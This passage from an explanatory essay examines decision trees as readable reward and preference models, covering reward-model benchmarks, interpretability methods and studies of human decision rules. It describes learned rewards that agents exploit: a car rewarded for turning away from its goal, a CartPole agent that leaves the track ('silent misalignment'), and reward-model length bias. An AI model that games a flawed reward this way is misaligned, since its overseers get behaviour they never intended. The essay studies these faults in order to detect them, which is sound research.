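The overlap between helpfulness and preference isn't complete. The second answer had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, which leaves about 27% tied. Annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of those ties, which is about 12% of all pairs, or roughly one in six of the pairs in which they had a preference. A split on helpfulness can't explain those choices, but the high correlation suggests that it explains most of the others almost by definition.

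The second split has a similar problem, because correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94. Coherence, complexity and verbosity are less closely related to the verdict, but annotators agreed about them much less, and a noisy rating predicts choices poorly even if the quality matters a great deal. Coherence also had little room to vary, since answers averaged 3.64 out of 4 on it. The order of the splits therefore depends on how reliably people rated each quality and how much it varied, as well as on how much they cared about it.

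For GPT-4o, the first split isn't circular, because it uses people's ratings to predict the model's choices. But it reveals little beyond GPT-4o's tendency to choose the answer that people found better, which a simple count of agreements also shows.

The tree for Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because it starts with verbosity. Verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness in these data, so the tree can't be reproducing the human verdict. A developer can test the model's preference for longer answers, for example by padding good answers and having the model choose again. The tree doesn't show why the model has this preference. Llama-3.1-8B may favour length itself, or it may fail to detect factual errors and rely on length as the next best clue.

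Growing one tree for people and one for GPT-4o, both without the helpfulness rating, would better test whether they judge answers similarly. If both trees split on the same ratings at similar thresholds, that would show more than that people and GPT-4o usually agree.

### A reward model with a tree on top

Li's second project used the same kind of tree to predict which of two new answers people would prefer. Nobody has rated these answers, so a neural network supplies the ratings. Li started from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a reward model with 27 billion parameters that gives each answer a single score. Li replaced its last layer with one that predicts the five HelpSteer2 ratings and left the rest of the network unchanged. A depth-3 tree uses the differences between two answers' predicted ratings to estimate the probability that people prefer the first.

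The model's public description, RLHFlow's *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees*, uses a word problem as an example. Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1, and shares the rest equally with her two siblings. One answer correctly gives each person 3 apples. The other leaves Jane out of the count, divides 9 by 2, and gives each person 4.

| Predicted rating | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
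|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.72 | −0.26 | 3.98 |
| Correctness | 3.79 | −0.24 | 4.03 |
| Coherence | 3.66 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| Complexity | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Verbosity | 1.81 | 1.72 | 0.09 |

The model picks the correct answer. Its tree first splits on helpfulness, at a threshold within 0.03 of zero, so the first test is essentially which answer has the higher predicted helpfulness rating. If every leaf on one side of that split favours the first answer and every leaf on the other side favours the second, the deeper splits affect only the model's confidence in its choice. Its accuracy is then the same as that of the predicted helpfulness rating alone.

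Li tested the model on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks. Each task has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model passes if it picks the better answer. The overall score is the average over four categories. Li also built a smaller version from a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the scores as of January 2025.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
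|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B with tree | 95.4 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 99.2 |
| 27B base model | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| 8B with tree | 94.5 | 96.6 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
| 8B base model | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |

Both versions beat their base models in every category and made about a fifth fewer errors overall. These results at least show that a strong reward model can use a tree with at most eight leaves as its final step without getting worse at ranking answers.

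### Did the tree raise the score?

Li concludes that the tree captures human preferences accurately while remaining readable. But the tree models differ from the base models in having both a tree and a new last layer fitted to the HelpSteer2 ratings. Either change could have produced the gain.

A developer could separate them by combining the same five predicted ratings in another way, such as a weighted sum. Li's write-up doesn't include that comparison. It would take little computation, since only the step that combines the network's predictions would change.

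In the nearest published comparison, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained an earlier version of the 8B Skywork model to predict the same five ratings and combined them with a gating layer, a small network that sets the weights. The base model scored 92.5 on RewardBench. A version that predicted a single value for each rating scored 92.0, and two versions that learned a range for each rating scored 91.7 and 92.9, depending on the training method. Combining the ratings without a tree therefore changed the score by between −0.8 and +0.4 points, while Li's 8B tree model gained 1.4.

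This is mild evidence for the tree, but Lou and colleagues retrained the whole network and Li only the last layer, so the difference may have nothing to do with how the ratings were combined. Lou and colleagues also point out that the Skywork model had already been trained on HelpSteer2. When they started from a model that hadn't been, predicting the ratings and adding them up with fixed weights raised the score from 84.4 to as much as 89.9. New ratings can therefore produce a much larger gain than Li's without a tree.

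Other results suggest that there is little to gain from any clever combination of these five ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues turned their largest reward model's five predicted ratings into a single score for each answer with the formula

0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

The weights came from a search for the best benchmark score, and using helpfulness alone lowered that score by only 1.0 point. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 70B model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0, slightly better than the 92.4 of a model trained on all five ratings.

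The formula is also at least as easy to read as a depth-3 tree. It shows how many points an answer loses for verbosity. Unlike Li's tree, it gives each answer its own score.

### What the benchmark can show

A gain of 1.1 points on RewardBench means about 33 more tasks judged correctly, if every task counts equally. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on the test as close to saturation, which leaves little room to separate good models. It also warns that the test favours reward models trained on choices made by GPT-4.

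*HelpSteer2-Preference* shows how large that advantage can be. Its best model trailed the Skywork model, the earlier version of Li's 27B base model, by 5.7 points on hard chat. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts where people had decided the right answer. On the parts where GPT-4 had decided, the Skywork model, whose training data included GPT-4's judgements, led by 10.8 to 19.2 points. Li's models probably inherited some of this advantage. It would raise their scores and their base models' scores alike, so it matters more for their first place than for their gain over the base models.

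*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 tasks, most of them based on real users' prompts that no earlier test had used. In most tasks the model must pick one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. The best reached 84.1 in 2025, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 tested systems, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

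Li's 27B base model scored 75.3 on RewardBench 2. The tree model isn't on Malik and colleagues' list of top models, so it either scored below 72.5 or wasn't tested. Small leads on the original RewardBench didn't always carry over. The base model had been half a point ahead of its own earlier version there, but was half a point behind it on RewardBench 2.

Neither test involves training a chatbot. Malik and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reward model may be a poor choice for that training, and that performance can drop sharply if the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families.

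Li's model would also need changes to fill this role. Common training methods require a score for each answer, but the tree only compares two answers, and it has at most eight different outputs. A developer could score each answer by comparing it with a fixed reference answer, but most small improvements would then not change the score, as with the aircraft rewards.

The tree also can't compare answers to different prompts, which developers need to do when they pick the best examples from a large collection. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on this task, subtracting each prompt's typical score from the scores of its answers. This leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but the answers selected from the whole collection became worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0 to 4 helpfulness scale. A prompt's typical score therefore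 carries useful information, which is lost when a tree uses only differences. A developer can still recover it by using the predicted ratings directly.

### What a readable last step is good for

The tree has at most seven splits, but its inputs come from a network with 27 billion parameters. A reader can see that the wrong answer about the apples lost because its predicted helpfulness was low, but not how the network detected that the answer left out Jane. *DT-PBO*'s tree for patients' messages has the same limitation because a language model also supplies its features.

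Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object to all reward models that predict several ratings and then combine them. They argue that each rating is as opaque as the single score it replaces, and that people must be paid to rate thousands of answers.

The ratings can also be less accurate than their names suggest. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of existing, unchanged reward models to recognise qualities such as correctness, which is close to what Li did with the last layer. The 8B model with the best average sorted answers into "correct" and "incorrect" with 72.6% accuracy. Some of the errors may be in the labels, which came from an older dataset with only one annotator per answer. Still, a tree that splits on "correctness" is using the network's estimate of correctness,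 which may often be wrong.

A readable last step can expose some faults even if nobody understands the network. The tree in Li's smaller reward model tests verbosity and complexity below its first split on helpfulness, while the larger model's tree is closer to the human pattern. A developer who sees "verbosity" in a reward model's tree has good reason to check whether padding an answer makes the model more likely to prefer it.

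Reading the tree only reveals faults that have their own rating. None of the five scales would have revealed the reward that favoured goblins in ChatGPT's answers. The ratings themselves can also be biased. If the network tends to predict higher helpfulness for longer answers, the tree will show a split on helpfulness and no sign that length affected the rating.

Developers can test for this length bias by comparing the network's helpfulness ratings with people's. In HelpSteer2, people's helpfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.08 with answer length. If the network's predicted ratings for the same answers correlate much more strongly with length, the bias is in those predictions, and reading the tree would not have revealed it.

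### Looking for features inside the network

Zhang and colleagues try to make the features themselves readable. Their method, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any one time. In their largest model the list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for a given answer. The reward is a weighted sum:

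reward = (activity of feature 1 × its weight) + (activity of feature 2 × its weight) + …

Nobody chooses the features in advance or rates any answers. Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activated each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight. When the researchers changed the weight of a feature related to safety, the rewards for good answers to safety questions rose and other rewards barely changed. A reader can therefore adjust this model as well as inspect it, with fairly predictable effects.

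The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model nearly twice its size, so using readable features didn't obviously reduce accuracy. Replacing the autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

But 192 active features are far more than anyone can take in at once, and their descriptions are only approximate. For example, the passages for a feature that GPT-4o described as "ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions. SARM could reveal a bias that nobody thought to rate, but someone would have to find the feature among tens of thousands. Li's tree takes a minute to read but can reveal only a handful of biases. *SteerRM* (2026) avoids the search by looking for one known problem. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that respond to an answer's formatting, then reduces their influence on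 the reward.

### Judges that write down their reasons

Another approach is to have a language model explain its judgement in words. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a model scores answers on the HelpSteer2 scales and gives written reasons, and the system can then favour whichever mix of qualities a user wants. A reader who sees a 3.8 for correctness also gets an explanation, but it may not describe how the model produced the score.

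Asking for reasons can also make the judgements worse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used annotators' explanations of their choices to train a 70B model to write an explanation before naming the better answer. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 when trained only to name the better answer. The researchers note that they had only about 6,600 examples, written in a free style, and that more structured explanations might work better.

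Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for judging an answer, are more structured and more like a tree. A reader can check a rubric before anyone uses it and change a criterion without retraining anything. But in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a 4B judge did better without rubrics, scoring 56.5% on RewardBench 2 compared with 51.3% when it followed rubrics written by a model of the same kind. Both scores leave out the questions with several right answers. On the original RewardBench, the judge scored 78.7% without rubrics and 71.7% with them, and nearly all of the loss was in the safety category.

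A language model that judges answers with a rubric still has to interpret the rubric. The rubric question "Is the answer accurate?" is as easy to read as the tree's test "Is the difference in correctness above zero?", and in both cases a neural network determines whether the condition holds. However, the tree applies its thresholds exactly as written, whereas a language model may not apply a criterion it has been given.

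## Does a tree show how a person decided?

Suppose two tenants compare flats on three points: whether the rent is low, whether work is close and whether there is a garden. The first tenant compares rent, considers distance only if the rents are alike, and considers the garden only if the flats are still tied. The second gives a flat 4 points for low rent, 2 for being close to work and 1 for a garden, then takes the flat with the higher total. They make the same choice between every pair of flats, because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. A tree that predicts one tenant's choices perfectly therefore also predicts the other's, but it resembles only the first tenant's reasoning.

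Researchers could not tell the two tenants apart from any number of further choices between such flats, but the difference matters as soon as the flats change. If listings begin to mention parking, the tenant who goes by rent may treat it as one more tie-breaker. The tenant who adds up points may give it 3, and would then choose a close flat with parking over one whose only advantage is a low rent. To find out how someone decides, researchers need other evidence, such as what the person looks up first, how long they take or what they say while choosing.

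### Trees that stop early

Trees plausibly describe two habits of human thinking. People often care only whether a number crosses some threshold, and they often stop gathering information once they have enough to decide. Gerd Gigerenzer, Laura Martignon and other psychologists study fast-and-frugal trees, which take both habits to an extreme. *Can You Explain That, Better?* (2018) explains that every test in such a tree has at least one branch that leads straight to a decision. A fast-and-frugal tree with three tests therefore has only four leaves, while an ordinary tree of depth 3 can have eight.

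The best-known example, which goes back to work by Green and Mehr in 1997, is for deciding whether a patient with a suspected heart problem needs the coronary care unit:

- Does the electrocardiogram show a particular change (in the "ST segment")?
  - Yes: coronary care unit
  - No: is chest pain the main complaint?
    - No: regular bed
    - Yes: is any of five other warning signs present?
      - Yes: coronary care unit
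      - No: regular bed

A patient whose electrocardiogram doesn't show the change and whose main complaint is breathlessness gets a regular bed after two tests. None of the five other signs can alter that, whereas in a weighted sum they could if enough of them were present. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) points out that stopping early also saves effort, since some patients can skip tests that others need.

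The designers meant the chest-pain tree as an aid for doctors, so it isn't evidence of how doctors had been deciding. A similar tree from the first phase of Covid-19 comes closer to describing how people decided, because it was based on interviews with 17 doctors and hospital assistants in Tübingen about whom they sent to hospital. Researchers have also fitted such trees to records of decisions. *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (2018) cites Dhami's 2003 study of bail decisions in London, where the trees suggested that judges were deciding in a way that let them "pass the buck". That suspicion is useful, but it has the same weakness as the tree for the two tenants, because a judge who weighed everything and gave a few facts very heavy weights could leave the same record.

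The psychologists who work on these rules think people switch between simple and complex strategies depending on the task. This is believable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since someone whose choices don't fit a short tree may have switched to a complex one.

### Rules and exceptions in homelessness services

If people use simple rules for most cases and careful judgement for the rest, a short tree might separate the two. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) tried this in *Discretionary Trees*, using records of 12,715 households that sought help with homelessness in St. Louis, Missouri, between 2007 and 2014, when caseworkers had no formula for assigning services. The researchers grew a separate tree of depth 4 for each of four services, using 34 facts about each household, such as age, income and the number of calls to a hotline. They trained XGBoost, the boosted ensemble described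 earlier, on the same facts.

The table shows each model's AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random household that received the service above a random one that didn't. Guessing therefore scores 0.5.

| Service | Households | Short tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 4,441 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Transitional housing | 2,451 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Rapid rehousing | 846 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
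| Homelessness prevention | 4,977 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The researchers then counted every placement that differed from the trees' prediction as an act of discretion. They found 3,065 such placements among 12,546 records, or 24%. They looked closely at the 688 households that got transitional housing, the more intensive service, when the trees had predicted emergency shelter, and at the 749 that got emergency shelter when the trees had predicted transitional housing.

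Pokharel and colleagues compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size that had the same prediction. Both groups were less vulnerable than the random ones. According to a separate model of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, the 688 households also stood to gain an unusually large benefit from transitional housing, while the 749 stood to lose about as much as a random group. The researchers conclude that caseworkers mostly follow simple rules and make exceptions skilfully.

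The departures from the trees clearly weren't random. XGBoost predicted shelter placements far better from the same 34 facts, so many of the departures follow a regular pattern that a short tree can't express. Calling them exceptions assumes that the trees describe the caseworkers' routine, and this result is evidence against that. A caseworker who added up a dozen considerations the same way every time would depart from the trees like this without ever making an exception.

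In a later paper, *Budgeting Discretion*, the same researchers (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) note that no record of the routine exists for those years, so nobody can estimate how many of the supposed exceptions are just errors by the tree. They also acknowledge that the depth limit is part of their definition of discretion. Of the households for which the tree predicted shelter, 16.2% got transitional housing instead with trees of depth 2, and 9.4% with trees of depth 6. The findings about who benefited held at every depth they tried, which supports the pattern but doesn't show whether the exceptions were discretion or errors by the tree.

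Some of the departures from the predictions may only reflect whether a bed was free, which none of the 34 facts records. The odds that a household predicted to get transitional housing ended up in shelter were 19% lower when 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. Pokharel and colleagues interpret this as caseworkers rationing their exceptions, but accept that it also fits the simpler idea that caseworkers' discretion depends on how scarce places are.

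Even where the tree predicts correctly, its tests may not be the caseworkers' reasons. The tree for transitional housing favoured men with a monthly income of $666.50 or less who were young or had called the hotline before. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that being male may stand in for problems such as addiction, disability or mental illness. If so, a caseworker could have based the decision on addiction, even though the tree tested for gender.

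### What people say when choosing between patients

Asking people how they decide gives a different kind of evidence. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant reasoned aloud while comparing three pairs of patients, described by six facts such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list.

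Half of them used thresholds or reshaped a feature in some other way. Three considered only whether a patient had any dependents. One of them said that a parent's death causes enormous suffering whether it leaves one child or two. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Seven dismissed a feature when the two patients had similar values for it. A tree can express most of these habits easily. For example, it needs only one split to separate patients with dependents from those without.

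They differed more in how they combined the features. In hard cases, eight people settled on one feature that mattered most, often after setting others aside. Four gave each patient points. One person compared patients by years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close, much like a fast-and-frugal tree.

When comparing one pair of patients, three participants chose patient A in different ways, but their answers would look identical in a dataset of choices. One thought a two-year difference in waiting time was too small to matter and decided by years of life. Another ignored waiting time and working hours and found that all the remaining features favoured A. The third counted three features in favour of A and two in favour of B, and added that A's advantages were also more important.

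At the end of each interview, the interviewers described five strategies and asked how well each matched the participant's own. Most people chose the strategy of giving each feature a weight and adding or comparing the weights. A series of if-then statements with cutoffs came second. This is only weak evidence against trees, because people who preferred weights could say which weights were larger but not what the weights were. Keswani and colleagues also found this part of the interview not very useful, because many participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

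Reasoning aloud doesn't directly show how a person decides either. Tversky's participants, described earlier, were almost certain that their choices had been consistent when the data suggested otherwise. Some people's reasoning also changes as they describe it. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions during the interview, including one who had said that working hours shouldn't matter and then used them as a sign of quality of life. The interviews are still decent evidence that people use thresholds, and they are also evidence that no single way of combining features, whether a tree or a weighted sum, suits everybody.

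### A model built from these rules

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) turns such rules into a two-stage model. The first stage converts each feature of a patient into a score, using a separate curve for each feature. A curve can rise steadily, level off or jump at a threshold, but it can't change direction. The second stage adds up each patient's scores and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compare the totals.

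Suppose the model has learned to give a patient 0 points for having no dependents, 1.0 for one and 1.1 for two, plus 0 points for gaining one decade of life and 0.8 for gaining three. Patient A has one dependent and would gain one decade, for a total of 1.0. Patient B has no dependents and would gain three decades, for a total of 0.8. The model predicts a 55% chance that the person will choose A. If A had a second dependent, that would rise only to 57%, because this person cares mostly about whether a patient has any dependents. An ordinary weighted sum would have to add as much for the second dependent as for the first.

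One feature can also determine which curves apply to the others. For example, life gained might count only for patients without dependents. The model is then partly a tree, because a small tree selects the curves before the model adds up their scores.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in two existing datasets about kidney patients. One dataset had 15 participants, with an average of about 383 usable choices each, and the other had 40, with an average of about 330. They trained each model on 70% of a person's choices, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. They also created five artificial deciders with known rules. The table shows average accuracy.

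| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Artificial deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model (weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The tree did worst of these five throughout, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The logistic model worked from the differences between the two patients, while the tree apparently received both patients' raw values. As the section on learning trees explained, a comparison tree is inefficient with raw values. Cousins and colleagues also don't describe tuning the tree's size. These choices, rather than how people think, probably explain some of the 7 to 11 points by which the tree trailed the two-stage model.

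The near tie between the two-stage model and the plain weighted sum is more informative. If people use thresholds, the model that can represent them should predict better, and on real people it hardly did. But the data were poorly suited to detecting thresholds, because most features in these studies had only three values, such as zero, one or two dependents. With so few values, treating dependents as none-or-any differs from counting them mainly when one patient has one and the other has two.

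For one participant in the smaller study, Cousins and colleagues compared what a reader could learn from a logistic model, a decision tree and a two-stage model. All three showed that dependents and drinking mattered most. The logistic model also showed that past crimes hardly mattered. The tree did not show this, but it did show that the first dependent counted for much more than the second, and that life gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. The two-stage model showed all of this, as well as thresholds for life gained and drinking. It was 78% accurate, against 76% for the logistic model and 70% for the tree. But these patterns describe the fitted models, and the researchers had no account from the participant to check them against.

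### Deciders whose rules are known

The artificial deciders allow a proper check, because the researchers wrote the rules themselves.

| Decider | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | One point each for gaining more years of life, having any dependents and waiting over six years, plus random noise |
| 2 | Prefer a patient with any dependents, then the one who gains more years, then the one who has waited longer |
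| 3 | Add up points for years gained (with diminishing returns), the number of dependents and a wait of five years or more |
| 4 | Prefer the one who gains more years (with diminishing returns), then the one with more dependents, then the one who has waited longer |
| 5 | Count the features that favour each patient and choose the one with more |

On decider 1, the two-stage model was 76% accurate, the logistic model 74% and the tree 68%. No model could get close to 100%, because with the noise, a patient who is one point ahead wins only 84% of the time. The two-stage model's curves rose at the first dependent and after six years of waiting, as they should. A reader couldn't easily find either threshold in the logistic model or the tree.

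Deciders 2 and 4 rank their priorities, so a tree should suit them best. But for every individual decider except the first, Cousins and colleagues compare their model only with the logistic model and the neural network, so it is unclear whether the tree did well on those two.

The two-stage model beat both of these rivals on every decider except 5, the one that simply counts. This is awkward, since counting is one of the habits that inspired the model. The likely reason is that pure counting ignores how far ahead a patient is, which can lead to cycles. Suppose three patients have no criminal record and differ as follows:

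| Patient | Dependents | Decades of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on two of three features, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The two-stage model gives each patient a total, so, like a utility tree, it can't reproduce this cycle.

### Why counting looks like a ranking

A comparison tree can represent counting, but it needs many branches to express a rule that fits in one sentence. Suppose two patients differ on five features (dependents, life gained, waiting time, weight and past crimes) and a person chooses whichever patient is ahead on at least three. Each test in the tree asks whether one feature favours patient A. The tree can only track the count by having a separate branch for each sequence of answers. The test for the first feature appears once, the second twice, the third four times, and the fourth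 and fifth six times each, for a total of 19 tests and 20 leaves.

Nobody would want to read that tree, so a developer would probably limit its depth. If every combination of advantages is equally common, the best possible results are:

| Depth limit | Leaves needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 68.75% |
| 2 | 2 | 68.75% |
| 3 | 6 | 81.25% |
| 4 | 6 | 81.25% |
| 5 | 20 | 100% |

The second and fourth levels add nothing, so a program that stops when a split brings no improvement may never get past the first test. With a limit of 3, the tree might look like this:

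- Do dependents favour patient A?
  - Yes: does life gained favour A?
    - Yes: choose A
    - No: does waiting time favour A?
      - Yes: choose A
      - No: choose B
  - No: does life gained favour A?
    - Yes: does waiting time favour A?
      - Yes: choose A
      - No: choose B
    - No: choose B

The tree is short and predicts 81% of the choices. The person gives all five features equal importance, but the tree makes it seem that they think of dependents first, use waiting time to break ties, and don't care about weight or crime. Dependents are at the top only because they happened to fit the recorded choices slightly better, and another batch of choices from the same person could have put past crimes there instead.

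Fitting a weighted sum to the same five answers would reveal the mistake, because the weights would be roughly equal. Such weights wouldn't prove that the person decides by counting, as the tenants at the start of this section show, but they would be a good reason not to believe the ranking. The example with light and quiet had a similar problem, since a tree could only approximate a sum in steps. Here the approximation also misleads readers about what the person values.

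### A summary the person can correct

A tree may be useful even if it doesn't describe how anyone thinks. A hospital that wants a policy for allocating kidneys needs a rule that people will support, and a tree gives them a draft they can read and change. The interviews offer some support for this view, since participants who changed their minds partway through had no settled process for a model to recover, and many were already describing the policy they would recommend. Cousins and colleagues also say their model's assumptions describe how people would ideally decide, which may differ from how they actually decide.

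I'd put real weight on this reply if the person's approval were informed.

But omissions are hard to see. The person who counts might read the six-leaf tree, agree that dependents, life gained and waiting time all matter, and approve it without noticing that two features are missing. In the experiments with New York flats described earlier, seeing a model's weights didn't help people catch its mistakes, and sometimes made them worse at it.

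A better check is to show the person cases where the tree and a rival model disagree. For example, suppose one patient is ahead on dependents and life gained, but the other is ahead on waiting time, weight and past crimes. The six-leaf tree chooses the first patient and counting chooses the second. If the person agrees with counting, the tree is wrong even as a policy. If they agree with the tree, they may be adopting a priority they didn't have before. That is fine for a policy, but it would be a mistake to report it as a discovery about how they think.

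Some people will want more from a rule than acceptable results. One participant interviewed by Keswani and colleagues worried that an AI system wouldn't share their thought process and so might rank priorities differently. If the system is a tree, such a person can at least object to a specific part of it. The St. Louis trees would be a good place to try this, since a caseworker who saw the test for gender could say whether it was a proxy for addiction, reflected the kinds of beds available, or came from a habit that the service ought to drop.

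## What can reading a tree reveal about a learned model, and what can it not?

A tree can predict a person's choices without matching how the person decides. But when an agent is trained on rewards from a tree, the tree is the exact rule for those rewards, because each one comes from a leaf. Someone who reads all the tests and scores can therefore work out the reward for any situation, including one that never came up in training.

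The problem returns when a tree imitates another model, such as a neural network. The tree is then only a summary of that model, and it is no better than its fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the model agree. Even high fidelity doesn't show that they work the same way. In the example of light and quiet, a tree with 64 leaves agrees with the tenant's rule on 99.2% of flats, even though the rule adds two numbers and the tree compares each number with a series of thresholds.

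### Finding faults in a reward tree

The best evidence that reading a reward tree is useful comes from Bewley and Lecue. They used four simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there, landing a spacecraft gently, crossing a maze with lava and food, and driving a car around four obstacles to a goal. They trained an ordinary agent on a hand-written formula for each task and recorded its attempts. Then they learned reward trees from about 600 choices per task and trained new agents on the trees.

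| Who chose | What they compared | How the new agents did |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | Recordings of the first agent | Pendulum and car as good as the first agent, lander and maze slightly worse |
| 62 people | The same recordings | Pendulum and lander slightly worse than with the formula's choices, maze and car failed |
| The formula | The new agent's attempts as it learned | Similar to the first row |
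| One of the researchers | The new agent's attempts as it learned (lander and maze only) | Poor at first, nearly as good as the first agent once the choices covered more of the training |

The 62 people had also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and the ranking predicted which two would work.

Reading a tree sometimes confirmed that the reward was right. In one maze run, the leaf with the highest reward began 7.95 units across and 8.06 units up, and the food began at 8 in both directions. The car's tree, learned from the 62 people's choices, was a different matter. If we treat left and right alike and leave out one odd split, it looked like this:

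- Is the goal less than 1.16 away?
  - Yes: highest reward
  - No: is it less than 5.84 away?
    - Yes: smaller positive reward
    - No: is the car more than about 1.65 to either side of its starting line?
      - Yes: penalty
      - No: is the car facing more than about 124° away from the goal?
        - Yes: positive reward
        - No: penalty

The first two tests are sensible. The third keeps the car in a narrow corridor even when the goal is somewhere else, and the fourth rewards the car for turning away from a distant goal.

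Both are cases of causal confusion. The corridor came from the direction in which the car always started, as the first section explained. The fourth test came from how the car dealt with obstacles. In many successful runs, the car first drove away from the goal to get around an obstacle. In many failed runs, it drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle, where it spent a long time facing the goal. As a result, the moments when the car was far from the goal and facing it came mostly from failed runs.

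The tree also helped Bewley and Lecue trace what went wrong in training, because they could see how much reward the car collected from each leaf. Within the first 50 of 1,000 attempts, the car had learned to avoid the penalty for leaving the corridor, and after that it explored little. Its visits to the goal peaked around attempt 700 and then fell. Two attempts near the end ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, so their total rewards alone would have made both look like successes. The car reached the goal in one, but in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

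### A fault that ordinary tests would miss

The car's failure was obvious to anyone who watched it drive. Kalra and Brown found a more worrying case in CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their true rule gave one point for each step, out of 200, in which the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the middle of the track. They recorded the cart moving at random, used the true rule to choose the better recording in each pair, and fitted a soft tree with three splits to those choices.

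When the cart moves at random, the pole nearly always falls long before the cart reaches the edge. The choices therefore contained plenty of information about the pole's angle but very little about the cart's position. Kalra and Brown mapped how each split responded to every combination of angle and position. The splits depended mostly on the angle, and none of them captured the cart's position limit of 2.4.

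The table shows the agents' average score out of 200 under the true rule. In the last column, the cart started between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the middle.

| Reward used in training | Usual start | Start near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, likeliest leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, all leaves averaged | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

From the usual starting position, the agent trained on the tree's most likely leaf got a perfect score, so testing it there would not have revealed a problem. When it started near the edge, it still balanced the pole but let the cart leave the permitted part of the track. The neural network had the same fault. Its average score of 20.7 comes mostly from a few lucky runs, and the average over the middle half of its results was 8.8.

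Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, and point out that the tree exposes it before anyone trains an agent. This example is better evidence for reading trees than the car example, because performance in familiar conditions couldn't have revealed the fault. But Kalra and Brown had written the true rule themselves, so they already knew that position mattered, and the tree had only two features to check.

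### Noticing what is missing

A reader can examine each test in a tree, but the tree doesn't show which tests are missing. With two features, it is easy to see that one is barely used. The aircraft tree was built from a set of 30 possible features, and a reader would have to remember all of them to notice which ones are unused.

When a tree never tests a feature, a reader may not know why. In all of Bewley and Lecue's experiments with human choices, the trees tested only features of the situation, such as the distance to the goal, and never an action, such as how hard the car was steering. Perhaps people judge where an agent ends up and pay little attention to its controls, as other research suggests, but Bewley and Lecue are wary of drawing that conclusion in general. A feature can also be missing because of the penalty on tree size. They used the same penalty for all four tasks and found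 that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to it.

As a precaution, a reader can list the features that should matter before looking at the tree. If the tree omits one, the reader can check whether people were ever asked to compare options that differed in it. In CartPole, the reader would have found almost no recordings of an upright pole near the edge of the track. A few extra comparisons between an upright pole in the middle and one past the edge would have supplied the missing data.

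### Why the tree has these tests

The tree for the car showed the reward but not why it had come out that way. Bewley and Lecue reconstructed the explanation above from what they knew of the recordings.

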